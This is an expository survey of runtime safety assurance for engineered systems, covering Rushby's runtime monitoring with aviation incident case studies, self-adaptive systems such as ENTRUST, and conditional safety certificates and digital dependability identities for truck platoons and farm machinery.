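A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions, S describes the system, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that the statements on its left together prove the one on its right. For the taxiing aircraft, R might be that its offset stays within the limit. The assumptions might include a crosswind below 10 knots, markings that the sensors can detect, and brakes that release on command.

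If the wind rises to 15 knots, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to this aircraft, which might not stay near the line. A violated assumption therefore removes support for the requirement without showing that the system has failed to meet it. The 2015 proposal also starts from doubts in the argument, but it aims to compute a level of confidence, whereas Rushby's checks give a yes or no.

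This form also helps estimate risk. If S is accurate, R can fail only when at least one assumption is false, so the chance of R failing is at most the sum of the chances of each assumption being false. With five assumptions, each false in at most one operation in 10 million, R fails in at most one operation in 2 million, even if the assumptions tend to fail together. A monitor that stops the aircraft in time can reduce the risk from the assumption it checks, but not from the other four.

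### What to monitor

Rushby proposes monitoring assumptions, anomalies and safety properties.

| What engineers monitor | What the software compares | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Readings with the assumptions in the assurance case | Log the violation and wait for clearer signs of trouble, or start a repair or recovery |
| Anomalies | The program's behaviour with its behaviour in tests | Log the difference for later testing, or start a recovery if an error seems likely |
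| Safety properties | The system's behaviour with safety claims from the hazard analysis | Find the fault as far as necessary and start a recovery |

Logging a violated assumption can be enough because the assumption may not matter at the time. For example, a crosswind doesn't threaten an aircraft parked at the gate.

Anomaly monitoring comes from computer security, where a monitor raises an alarm if a program stops behaving as usual. Security researchers often work out what is usual by analysing the program's code. This can detect a virus, because the virus changes the program, but it would not detect a design flaw that was in the code from the start. Rushby would instead record the program's behaviour during tests, such as the order of its steps. Critical software is tested so thoroughly that engineers should already have found and fixed any flaw that appeared during the tests. An alarm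 could still be false, because the program might only have met a harmless situation that nobody tested.

Rushby would take the safety properties to monitor from claims about the whole aircraft, because a violation of one of those is a more definite sign of danger than a violation of a software requirement. He expects little benefit from monitoring the software's own requirements. The aviation guidelines are already good at ensuring that code meets its requirements, and each part of a system can meet its own while the whole system is in trouble.

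Rushby suggests diagnosing a fault only precisely enough to choose a response. NASA's Faultfinder system for jet engines, for example, had only four actions to choose from: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher.

### The Boeing 777 near Perth

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing after leaving Perth when its displays showed it approaching its maximum speed and stall speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth. The fault was in a unit that measures the aircraft's motion, where two accelerometers had failed.

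Rushby uses this incident to show that engineers cannot monitor every assumption. By his account, the unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although the restart procedure assumed at most one. He argues that monitoring this assumption was not feasible because software cannot always tell which components are faulty.

The ATSB's official report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), gives a different sequence. One accelerometer failed in June 2001, and the unit stopped using it. After a restart, the software no longer treated it as faulty. Another accelerometer failed during the 2005 flight, about a second before the upset, and the software replaced its data with the false readings from the first. The aircraft's maintenance computer still had a record of the 2001 failure, but the unit's start-up software did not check it.

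A monitor could therefore have compared the unit's list of working sensors with that record before take-off. Rushby's general point holds, since many faults leave no record, but this incident is a weaker example of it than he suggests. However, an engineer who had thought of this monitor would probably have corrected the start-up software instead.

Rushby offers anomaly monitoring as the alternative. Testers had never tried this exact sequence of a failure with high readings, a restart and another large failure, so a comparison with test behaviour might have raised an alarm. It might also have raised false alarms, because the manufacturer found four other cases of two failed accelerometers in the same type of unit, none of which led to reports of erroneous data. If the alarm had come only when the second accelerometer failed, the crew would have had about a second to react. Rushby suggests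 switching the autopilot to another data source, which software could do in time.

The aircraft already had a similar protection. Its flight computer compared the accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and limited the effect of extreme values. The designers had added this function to deal with bad data. Analysis and testing then indicated that such data could not occur, but the manufacturer kept the function, and the ATSB found that it prevented a more severe upset. This is the best evidence for runtime checks in Rushby's three incidents, because the check worked in a situation that engineers had ruled out before approval.

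### The Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine over the Netherlands, and another engine began to fail a few minutes later. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but it was in the wrong tanks. Two computers were supposed to move it automatically to the tanks that fed the engines. Both had developed faults, and the one in charge could no longer control the pumps and valves. The crew opened valves between the tanks by hand, which saved the second engine, and landed safely at Amsterdam.

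The failure looks hard to monitor because it was something that did not happen. Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. A monitor can detect when a safety property fails, but it can never show that a liveness property such as "the pumps eventually move the fuel" has failed, because they might still do so later. Rushby solves this by adding a deadline. "The pumps run at least once an hour" is a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation after an hour without pumping.

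According to AAIB's *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007), automatic fuel transfers stopped at 19:34, almost eight hours before the first engine lost power. Checking every hour for a transfer would have given the crew nearly seven hours' warning. But a one-hour limit between transfers might not suit the whole flight. Early on, the computers keep each outer engine's feed tank between 17,200 and 18,200 kilograms by topping it up from the centre tank. The failed engine used 1,000 kilograms in about half an hour, so a one-hour limit is reasonable while the centre tank has fuel. Once the centre tank is empty, the next top-up may not be due until the feed tank falls to 4,000 kilograms. On this flight, the feed tank took nearly six hours to fall from 17,200 to 4,000 kilograms, and hourly checks could have given repeated false alarms in that time.

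The aircraft already had a check for this stage of the flight. A warning was due at 19:41, when the feed tank fell below 17,200 kilograms while the centre tank still held fuel. The AAIB concluded that the computer in charge was probably still generating warnings, but its data connections had failed, so the crew never saw them. The other computer did not take over, possibly because earlier faults had given it a lower health rating. A separate unit also produced a backup low-fuel signal, but the flight warning system disregarded it because at least one of the two fuel computers still seemed to be working.

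The crew therefore needed a warning independent of the faulty computers more than they needed a better property to monitor. The investigators' summary, the AAIB's *Report on the incident to Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2007), recommended that regulators require an independent low-fuel warning on large aeroplanes, as European rules already did for small aeroplanes and helicopters.

False alarms had also made faults in these computers seem routine. Each computer had two processors, one checking the other, and they often disagreed only because their clocks were not synchronised. Crews were used to resetting the computers, and a notice had told them they could leave a single failure unlogged if the reset worked.

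### American Airlines Flight 903

On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 near West Palm Beach, Florida, slowed down, stalled and rolled steeply from side to side. The computers behind its displays were designed to detect unreliable data, and reset and tested themselves if the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so they reset even though the data were correct.

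The captain reported losing the displays for two to three seconds, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998). This left the crew with only standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude when, in the first officer's words, "the situation was at its gravest". They recovered after losing about 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously hurt.

The reset did not cause the upset. NTSB Reports (1997), an independent website that reproduces the official finding, gives the cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and use proper stall recovery techniques. The finding does not mention the displays, so it is unclear how much the reset hindered the recovery. But the reset made a dangerous situation worse by removing information the pilots needed, and the NTSB recommended changing the software so that this could not happen again.

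The check itself assumed that the aircraft would never actually roll faster than 40 degrees per second. This is reasonable in normal flight but false in an upset. Rushby concludes that engineers should consider the whole aircraft when choosing automatic responses. Resetting a display computer is a sensible way to deal with bad data if nobody is relying on the display. A safer design might first check whether independent sensors agree, or mark the reading as doubtful but leave it on the screen.

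### Adding to approval, not replacing it

Rushby wanted runtime checks to supplement approval before deployment, not replace it. He thought traditional methods worked so well that accidents seldom happened in conditions the designers had anticipated, so runtime checks were mainly for unanticipated conditions, such as major structural damage. Adaptive software might be able to keep a damaged aircraft flying, but engineers cannot test it against every possible kind of damage. A monitor could at least check that the software does not break essential safety rules in the attempt.

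He also proposed using monitors to detect failures in certified software. He admits this is more controversial because certified software in a critical system is not supposed to fail, although the Boeing and Airbus incidents show that it sometimes does.

Rushby's slides *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (2008) describe a modest and an ambitious approach to runtime certification. In the modest approach, software monitors the safety case's assumptions and triggers a recovery if one fails. In the ambitious approach, software also works out how to keep the system safe, treating the problem as a game against the environment and searching for a strategy that works whatever the environment does. This may be easier than proving safety in advance, because the software has access to the system's current state and may need to look only a short way ahead.

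Under either approach, the authority would still have a lot to examine before approval. For the ambitious version, it would have to judge the models and the method that turns them into actions, because the actions would not exist yet. It would also need evidence that the monitors work and that their responses are safe, given what happened on Flight 903.

### What a monitor cannot establish

A monitor cannot establish that the list of assumptions is complete. On the taxiing aircraft, monitors for controller faults and unreadable markings would show nothing wrong if a brake locked. A monitor for the aircraft's distance from the centreline would detect a deviation whatever its cause, so there is good reason to monitor safety properties as well as assumptions.

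Detecting a problem also doesn't guarantee that there is time to deal with it. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 25 knots, about 13 metres per second, and its heading is 10 degrees off the centreline. It moves sideways at about 2.2 metres per second. If the system takes one second to react and the brakes then slow the aircraft by 3 metres per second every second, it will travel about 7 metres sideways before it stops. An alarm at the edge of the runway would be accurate but too late to keep the aircraft on it. No monitor can block a skid the way the monitor in Rushby's 2007 example can block a bad request, before it has any effect.

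A monitor that raises no alarm shows at most that the system has not violated the property so far. A proof covers every state the system could reach under the proof's assumptions, including states it has never been in. For rare failures, the absence of alarms is weak evidence of safety, as is a short accident-free record, because a rare failure may not have had time to occur.

A monitor also cannot show that its property is the right one. Rushby traces the A340 emergency to faulty requirements, so a monitor that checked the fuel computers against their low-level requirements would have missed the problem. Under Rushby's proposals, engineers still have to decide which properties matter, and the authority still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

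## Models at runtime and assurance for software that adapts itself

A monitor can detect that an assumption has failed, but it cannot find a better configuration. Software that reconfigures itself needs to predict how each option would perform. Many such systems use a model at runtime, a model of the system that software updates during operation and uses to make decisions. An ordinary design model describes the system as its engineers planned it and does not change when a part fails.

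The link between a runtime model and its system works in both directions. When a sensor fails, the software marks it as failed in the model, and when the software replaces it with a spare in the model, the real system switches to the spare. Computer scientists call a program's ability to inspect and change itself "reflection". *Use of software models during software execution* explains that different changes and analyses need different models. A list of parts and connections may be enough for replacing a failed part, but predicting battery life also requires energy-use figures.

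The idea of using models at runtime grew out of model-driven engineering, in which developers model a program first and derive much of the code from the model. Researchers in that field held their third workshop on runtime models in Toulouse in 2008, and *Workshop Models@run.time 2008* (2008) collects the papers. In October 2009, three of the organisers, Gordon Blair, Nelly Bencomo and Robert France, presented the idea to a wider readership in the magazine *Computer* as a way to manage the complexity of software that adapts during operation. Such software also raises a safety problem, because a system that changes itself after approval may need new assurance when it changes. In *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2014) consider research on runtime models fundamental to providing that assurance.

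### The adaptation loop

A self-adaptive system usually has a controller that repeats four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean. Its three sensors all measure the same thing, such as salinity, and it can change its speed and switch each sensor on or off.

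Suppose one sensor slows from four measurements a second to one. The controller receives the new rate (monitor) and puts it into the model. It then uses the model to predict how the vehicle would perform with each combination of sensors and speed, and picks the best (analyse). It works out the order in which to make the changes (plan), then makes them (execute).

### What a machine could take over from the safety engineer

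Trapp and Schneider (2014), in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*, asked how much of the safety engineer's work could move into such a loop. Open adaptive systems connect to partners unknown at design time and change their own configuration. Examples include cars that communicate with each other and operating theatres with plug-and-play equipment. No expert will be there to assess each new combination, so the systems have to assess it themselves. Safety standards were far from allowing this. According to Trapp and Schneider, many, including the widely used IEC 61508, even prohibited dynamic reconfiguration.

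Safety engineers normally start with a hazard analysis, then verify the design, write the safety case and obtain a certificate. Trapp and Schneider took these steps in reverse order, starting with the certificate because it leaves the machine the least to do.

| Moved to runtime | What the machine takes over | What people still settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates | Checking the conditions attached to each guarantee, and combining the certificates of connected systems | The argument, the evidence and every guarantee on offer |
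| Safety cases | Checking whether evidence still applies, repeating planned tests, and changing the argument or withdrawing a guarantee | The safety goals, the tests and the pass marks |
| Verification and validation models | Devising new tests and pass marks, and possibly finding and removing faults | The hazards and the safety goals |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | Looking for new hazards, reassessing risks and changing the safety goals | The method of analysis |

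If the taxiing aircraft switched to a backup camera, software with a certificate at runtime would look up the guarantee that experts had approved for that camera, which might hold only up to 10 knots. With a safety case at runtime, it would detect that some test results applied only to the main camera and repeat the planned checks on the backup. With verification models, it could devise new tests for the backup. With hazard analysis at runtime, it might determine that an aircraft taxiing at 10 knots could still be on the runway when another one lands, and add a safety goal that nobody had written.

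A machine needs almost no judgement to check a certificate, because each condition is either true or false. Using a safety case at runtime also takes little judgement if engineers have prepared a few alternative arguments, but a lot if the software has to construct its own. Software that sets its own acceptance criteria has to decide how much evidence is enough, which human assessors often disagree about. If it also performs hazard analysis, it has to decide what could cause harm and how serious the harm would be.

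Trapp and Schneider expect authorities to become less willing to accept an approach as the machine takes over more, though they call this a qualitative estimate because there was no practical experience to base it on. Moving more activities to runtime adds flexibility. Certificates can cover only "known unknowns", situations that engineers foresaw without knowing which of them would occur. A system that must change its own requirements in a situation nobody foresaw would need all four activities at runtime.

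Trapp and Schneider therefore recommend mixing the approaches. Each module would use the simplest approach that its adaptation allows and present a certificate to the modules around it. An especially unpredictable module could have a conventional monitor around it instead. They had developed a type of runtime certificate, the conditional safety certificate, so they were ranking their own method as the most acceptable. Their reasoning still seems right, since an authority can examine a fixed list of conditions before approval but cannot examine a test that the software has not yet generated.

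In 2014 they found almost nothing beyond the certificates. Some researchers' software repeated planned checks at runtime, but no method adapted the line of argument, devised new tests, or looked for new hazards. *Living Safety Arguments for Open Systems* later proposed automatically adapting a hand-written argument to new information about the operating environment, and used cooperating drones as one test case.

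### Dynamic safety management

Trapp then used runtime models for a different purpose, to let a system perform better when conditions are good. *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (2018) outlines a framework that combines monitoring with safety models at runtime, so that a system can assess its own safety and manage itself accordingly. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argue that designing an autonomous system for the worst case in every situation would make it too expensive to develop. They want the system to consider the risk in its actual surroundings and optimise its performance within the limits set by that risk.

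A hypothetical self-driving car can see 50 metres of clear road and needs one second to react. On a wet road, where it can slow by 3 metres per second every second, it must stay below about 52 km/h to stop in time. On a dry road, where it can slow by 7, the limit is about 73 km/h. A worst-case design would keep the car to 52 km/h in all weathers, whereas dynamic safety management would let it go faster when the road was dry.

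Denney and Pai fear that this kind of trade-off could start practical drift. An authority could reduce the danger by approving the rule that links speed to grip, so that the car would never relax a limit by itself. The authority would then have to judge the grip estimate as well as the brakes. The approach was still incomplete several years later, when *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider and two co-authors, 2024) described a vision for it and some existing building blocks.

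### How ENTRUST completes an argument

Calinescu and colleagues call their method ENTRUST. The team included Habli, who had helped write the 2015 proposal, and Kelly. In Trapp and Schneider's terms, ENTRUST produces a safety case at runtime with a fixed line of argument. Engineers draw the whole GSN diagram before the system enters service but leave some boxes blank, and software fills them in after each adaptation.

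The underwater vehicle has four requirements:

- R1: It takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels.
- R2: Its sensors use at most 120 joules over the same distance.
- R3: If several configurations satisfy R1 and R2, it uses the one with the lowest cost.
- R4: If the controller does not find a suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, the vehicle stops.

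The cost is w₁E + w₂/v, where E is the energy the sensors use over 10 metres, v is the speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ show how much the operator cares about saving energy and finishing quickly.

ENTRUST has seven stages, five before the system starts running and two that repeat during operation. Engineers first build two kinds of model. They adapt the first, which describes the controller, from a reusable template. The second describes the vehicle's sensors as a Markov chain, in which a sensor moves between states such as "measuring" and "measurement accurate" at given rates and probabilities. Values that nobody can know in advance, such as a sensor's future measurement rate, remain as symbols.

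In the second stage, engineers verify the controller with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. They check nine general properties, such as that the controller never gets stuck and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes. They also check R4, which does not depend on how the sensors perform. In the third stage, they add the results to the diagram. They then assemble the controller and deploy the system. A trusted program runs the controller models directly, so the engineers don't have to translate them into code and show that the translation is correct.

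| Part of the argument | Evidence | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| The controller works as intended | Model checking | Before deployment |
| The software that runs the controller is reliable | Tests and the model checkers' track record | Before deployment, and reusable in other systems |
| R4: the vehicle stops if necessary | Model checking | Before deployment |
| R1 to R3: measurements, energy and cost | Analysis of the updated Markov chain | After each adaptation |
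| The requirements are right and the vehicle obeys commands | Ordinary safety engineering | Outside ENTRUST |

The sixth stage is the adaptation loop. In the paper's example, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements a second, when sensor 3 slows to one a second. The vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so it now takes only about 18 measurements in that distance and would break R1 even if they were all accurate.

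The controller puts the new rate into the Markov chain and checks 147 configurations (seven sensor combinations at 21 speeds each). It discards those that break R1 or R2 and picks the lowest-cost configuration from the rest, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. The vehicle then takes about 28 measurements per 10 metres. These use about 77 joules and switching the sensors adds 11, for a total well below the limit. The controller switches sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, then changes the speed.

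In the seventh stage, software fills in the diagram's blank boxes with the new configuration and the analysis results. The vehicle would behave the same without this stage, because the controller has already made its choice. The completed diagram records why that choice was acceptable. ENTRUST stores every version so that auditors can examine past decisions, and a human operator can use the diagram to approve a major change before it happens.

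### What the case studies measured

The second case study is a foreign exchange trading system that calls six online services, including one that reports exchange rates. Two suppliers offer each service, which gives 2⁶ = 64 configurations. A run must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 and take no more than 5 seconds. If the controller cannot find a suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change, the system stops placing orders.

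Calinescu and colleagues ran both systems in simulated environments and introduced faults and recoveries. The controllers adapted correctly each time. Over 2,100 simulated seconds, an underwater vehicle that kept its original configuration would at times have taken only 13, 15 or 7 accurate measurements per 10 metres. In further experiments with three to six sensors and random costs, the controller always found a configuration that met R1 to R3 when one existed, and stopped the vehicle when none did.

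| | Underwater vehicle | Trading system |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 147 | 64 |
| Checking one controller property before deployment | Usually several minutes, at most 12 | Usually several minutes, at most 12 |
| Checking all configurations after a change | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| Checking one configuration | Under 10 milliseconds | Under 30 milliseconds |

These times are for a laptop, and the trading system's slowest checks come close to its 2-second limit. Checking time also grows exponentially with the size of the system. Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations, but checking that many would require a longer limit or a faster method. With three suppliers for each service, the trading system would have 729 configurations, which would take about 22 seconds at 30 milliseconds each. With a fourth sensor, the underwater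 vehicle would have 315 configurations, which would take more than 3 seconds. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had stored recent results and checked likely configurations in advance, which often cut the average time by more than a factor of ten.

A controller that runs out of time falls back on R4. Stopping is reasonable for a survey vehicle in open water but would be dangerous for a car on a motorway, so the fallback needs its own safety argument. The proof also establishes less than R4 requires. The formula the engineers checked guarantees that after 2 seconds the controller will eventually plan a stop, but it sets no deadline for planning the stop or for the vehicle to come to rest. Calinescu and colleagues leave the timing of the vehicle's response to ordinary engineering.

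The diagram's top claim, that the system meets its requirements "at all times", is also too strong. If the analysis takes 1.5 seconds, a vehicle moving at 2.8 metres per second travels about 4 metres in the old configuration before it can adapt, and it may not meet R1 over that distance. A more accurate claim would be that the vehicle meets its requirements again within a stated time after a change.

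Calinescu and colleagues also conclude that ENTRUST generates valid assurance cases. They judged this themselves, using guidelines from safety standards, and acknowledge that nobody had tested the method in the real world or gathered the evidence a regulator would need. The experiments support the adaptation decisions better than they support the assurance arguments, which no independent assessor had checked for flaws.

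### When the runtime model is wrong

The evidence for R1 to R3 is about the model, so it applies to the real vehicle only if the model is accurate. In the case study, the controller starts a new analysis only when a sensor's measurement rate changes. It does not check whether the measurements are still accurate. With about 28 measurements per 10 metres, at least 71 per cent have to be accurate to satisfy R1. If algae grew on the sensors and only 60 per cent were accurate, the vehicle would collect about 17 accurate measurements, too few for R1. The measurement rate would not change, so the controller would not start a new analysis and the diagram would still show that the vehicle met R1.

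The cost rule leaves little margin for such errors. For any set of sensors, the cost falls as the vehicle speeds up, so the controller chooses the highest speed at which the model predicts enough accurate measurements. In the example, the model must have predicted fewer than 20 at the next speed on the list, 3.4 metres per second, or the controller would have chosen that speed. Engineers could widen the margin by requiring the model to predict, say, 25, but this would slow the survey.

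Calinescu and colleagues answer that engineers can build accurate models from system logs and design diagrams, and that software can keep correcting the numbers in those models from observations of the running system. Their argument pattern includes a claim that the development process was suitable, which covers the use of these methods. They leave support for that claim to existing assurance processes.

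This is a reasonable answer for numbers that software can observe often, but the case studies did not test it. In the experiments, the controllers received the correct new values, whereas a real trading system would usually have to estimate a supplier's reliability from its successes and failures. In one scenario, reliability drops from 0.976 to 0.9, but there is a 39 per cent chance that the next 20 calls will include no more than one failure, which would look normal. The 2 seconds in the table do not include the time needed to notice the change.

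Correcting the numbers does not help if the model leaves something out. The Markov chain has no state for a flooded hull, so no choice of rates would make it predict one. Engineers can guard against some omissions by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. For example, they could check the underwater vehicle's sensors against each other and distrust the model if they disagree. That works for measurements the vehicle takes several times a second, but not for a failure that the model predicts once in a million missions.

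A wrong model matters more when a system uses it to relax a safety limit. If the car in the earlier example mistook a wet road for a dry one, it would drive at 73 km/h and need about 90 metres to stop, with only 50 metres of clear road ahead. A car designed for the worst case would drive at 52 km/h regardless of any estimate of the road's condition, so it would stop in time.

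## Conditional safety certificates and digital dependability identities

The engineers who modelled ENTRUST's underwater vehicle knew all of its parts, but nobody has that knowledge when machines from different makers are first connected in the field. A farmer might connect one company's tractor to another company's baler, which picks up rows of cut hay and rolls them into bales. With tractor implement management (TIM), the baler steers the tractor along the row, sets its speed and stops it when a bale is ready. If the tractor then moved off by itself, it could kill a bystander. Neither company can write a complete safety case for the pair, because neither knows how the other's machine can fail.

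*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) reports that the TIM products then on sale worked only for pairs of machines that their makers had analysed together. Analysing every combination becomes impractical as the number of makers grows. If ten companies each made a tractor, a baler, a display and a crop scanner, there would be 10,000 possible combinations but only 40 machines. It would be much easier to assess each machine once and let software check whether a given combination is safe.

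Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are meant to make this possible. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed them at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute. Schneider's thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), includes the protocols that machines use to evaluate the certificates.

### What a ConSert contains

A guarantee is a safety property that a machine provides to others, such as "the tractor will not move off by itself". A demand is a safety property that the machine needs from a partner. Runtime evidence is the result of a yes-or-no check during operation, such as a check of the temperature or a sensor's health. Engineers connect all three with a Boolean function, a formula built from "and" and "or", which shows what must be true for each guarantee to hold. Demands alone would not be enough, because a combination of safe components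 is not necessarily safe.

In the baler example, Schneider and colleagues assume that manufacturers have agreed that whoever makes the controlling application is responsible for the whole combination. The baler's maker therefore starts with the hazards of the combination, such as the tractor moving off when it should be standing still. Near houses, where bystanders are more common, preventing this requires performance level d under the agricultural safety standard ISO 25119. Elsewhere the less demanding level c is enough.

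The maker can then offer three guarantees. The best allows full automation anywhere. The second allows it only in certain areas, so it needs runtime evidence of the baler's location, perhaps from GPS and an annotated map, and this check has to be safe too. The third always holds but allows very little automation, with no automatic steering or moving off from standstill.

The baler's maker decides who should deal with each possible cause of a hazard. Ordinary safety engineering covers faults inside the baler. If the fault could be in the tractor, the baler's maker can design the baler to tolerate it or demand that the tractor's maker rule it out. The baler's maker writes one Boolean function for each guarantee and must show that the guarantee holds whenever the function is true. Safety experts, an independent organisation or an authority then check the whole argument by hand before issuing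 the certificate.

When the farmer connects the machines, software starts with those that depend on no others. It finds their best available guarantees and passes the results up to the baler, whose guarantee determines what the farmer can switch on. It can repeat the evaluation if conditions change. Each check always gives a yes or no, as with Rushby's runtime checks, but a ConSert also includes approved alternatives for when a condition fails.

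### Two trucks in a platoon

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, apply the method to two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the leader, and software controls the follower's speed and braking. The hazard is a gap shorter than the safe distance, which they define as

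d = v_F ρ + ½aρ² + (v_F + aρ)²/(2b_F) − v_L²/(2b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The follower might accelerate at rate a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_F. The leader brakes at a rate of at most b_L. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last subtracts the leader's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

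The follower has overall responsibility because it is the only truck that can make the platoon safe if the radio link fails. It gets the leader's speed by radio because the leader's own sensors can measure it better. An error matters most if the reported speed is too high, because the leader would then stop sooner than the follower expects.

| Truck | Guarantee | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high | Wheel-speed sensors and engine-based speed estimate both healthy |
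| Leader | Reported speed is at most 4 km/h too high | Engine-based speed estimate healthy |
| Leader | None: no safe speed reading | Nothing |
| Follower | High quality: safe platooning with a short gap | Leader's 2 km/h guarantee; radio delay under 300 milliseconds; follower's own speed reading healthy |
| Follower | Medium quality: safe platooning with a longer gap | Leader's 4 km/h guarantee; the same two checks |
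| Follower | None: no safe platooning | Nothing |

Reich and colleagues do not give the gaps, so these values are illustrative. Both trucks report 80 km/h and can brake at exactly 6 m/s². The follower takes half a second to react, during which it might be accelerating at 0.5 m/s², so its stopping distance is about 53.3 metres. If the leader is actually travelling at 78 km/h, it stops in 39.1 metres, so the safe gap is about 14 metres.

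Now the leader's wheel-speed sensors fail. The leader can no longer give the 2 km/h guarantee, but the 4 km/h one still holds. The follower's software detects that a condition of the high-quality guarantee no longer holds and falls back to the medium-quality one. It must allow for the leader travelling at 76 km/h and stopping in 37.1 metres, so the gap must grow to about 16 metres. If the engine-based estimate failed too, the follower would have to end the platoon. Without the fallback, the designers would have to keep the trucks 16 metres apart all the time or end the platoon as soon as the wheel-speed sensors failed.

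The formulas do not cover the change from one guarantee to the other. When the sensors fail, the trucks are 14 metres apart, 2 metres too close for the new guarantee. If the follower slows by 1 metre per second every second while the leader keeps its speed, it needs 2 seconds to gain the missing 2 metres, and the leader could brake hard in that time. Engineers could deal with this by adding a small reserve to the normal gap.

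They also have to choose which uncertainties justify a demand. In this example, the wheel-speed sensors shorten the gap by only about 2 metres. Reich and colleagues mention 9.81 metres per second squared, the acceleration due to gravity, as a possible worst-case assumption for the leader's braking. With that value, the high-quality gap would be about 29 metres instead of 14. A guarantee about the leader's braking would therefore shorten the gap far more than the second speed measurement does, but the leader's maker would have to guarantee that its truck cannot brake harder than a specified limit.

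### Digital dependability identities

Engineers can derive such conditions only from a full safety argument. A digital dependability identity (DDI) is a machine-readable model of a component's safety and dependability information that accompanies the component. It contains claims about what the component guarantees, the evidence for those claims, and the component's demands on other systems. The evidence can include hazard analyses, fault trees and security analyses. The maker produces the DDI during design, gets it certified when the component is released, and is supposed to maintain it while the component is in use.

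Schneider and colleagues created the Open Dependability Exchange (ODE) format so that companies could exchange this information without all using the same tools and methods. *Open Dependability Exchange Metamodel* (2023) lists the format's main parts as system architecture, hazard and risk analysis, failure models and safety requirements. The format's second version added security. The argument uses the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard that can also represent GSN diagrams.

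In a supply chain, a component maker exports a DDI from its existing tools. The company that builds the complete system imports it and combines it with the DDIs of other parts. DEIS's *Engineering Framework for the Generation and Integration of Digital Dependability Identities* describes this process for the European Train Control System, including how a buyer could use DDIs to choose between suppliers. DDIs should also make it easier to trace a change to one component through the system. This could save a lot of work in the car industry, where, according to Schneider and colleagues, a company may assess more than a thousand variants of a powertrain control system in a year.

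Suppliers can hide details they consider trade secrets, which may make them more willing to take part but could also conceal weaknesses their components share. Suppose two sensors from different suppliers each fail on one journey in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one journey in 100 million. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a chip they share, both fail on about one journey in 100,000. The buyer could not discover this shared cause from two DDIs that gave only overall failure rates.

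### Deriving a ConSert from a DDI

For the platoon, Reich and colleagues start with a DDI that covers both trucks, since the gap between them depends on both. They classify the hazard of too short a gap at ASIL D, the most demanding level in the car industry's safety standard. They then use fault trees to find its possible causes, such as underestimating the follower's reaction distance or overestimating the leader's braking distance.

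For each cause, engineers either assume the worst case or measure the actual value with a monitor reliable enough for ASIL D. They assign each measure to one of the trucks, preferring a division that leaves few demands between the trucks. Next they add variants, such as the two levels of speed error. Finally they remove everything the trucks do not need during operation, which leaves the guarantees, demands, Boolean functions and requirements for monitors. The result is the ConSert, the core of what they call a runtime DDI.

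The method gives engineers an order to work in and links each condition to the argument behind it, but people still make the important choices. The tools are also less complete than the concept. ConSerts fit into the exchange format as a technique alongside fault trees, but according to Fraunhofer IESE's *Digital Dependability Identity*, a page in its online book on ConSerts, developers have not yet fully integrated them.

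### What the DEIS project measured

Much of this work took place in DEIS, an EU-funded project that ran from 2017 to 2020. *Evaluation of a Dependability Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems* (Regan, Mc Caffery and colleagues) evaluates DDIs on four industrial systems: a General Motors system that monitors the health of people in a car, a truck platoon from the engineering company AVL, Portable Medical Technology's decision support app for cancer specialists, and Siemens' on-board part of the European Train Control System.

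Project members chose 58 of the 185 quality measures in three international standards. A team at each company then scored its own system from 0 to 1, with and without the DDI, using the formulas in the standards and its members' expert judgement. The table shows six of the 21 characteristics the teams scored, with the average gains Regan and colleagues report.

| Characteristic | GM | AVL | PMT | Siemens | Average gain (points out of 100) |
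|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.44 to 0.62 | 0.25 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.82 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 39.0 |
| Economic risk mitigation | 0.61 to 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.33 to 0.68 | 0.73 to 0.87 | 20.3 |
| Reliability | 0.71 to 0.77 | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.75 to 0.63 | 7.0 |
| Security | 0.60 to 0.68 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.20 | 16.5 |
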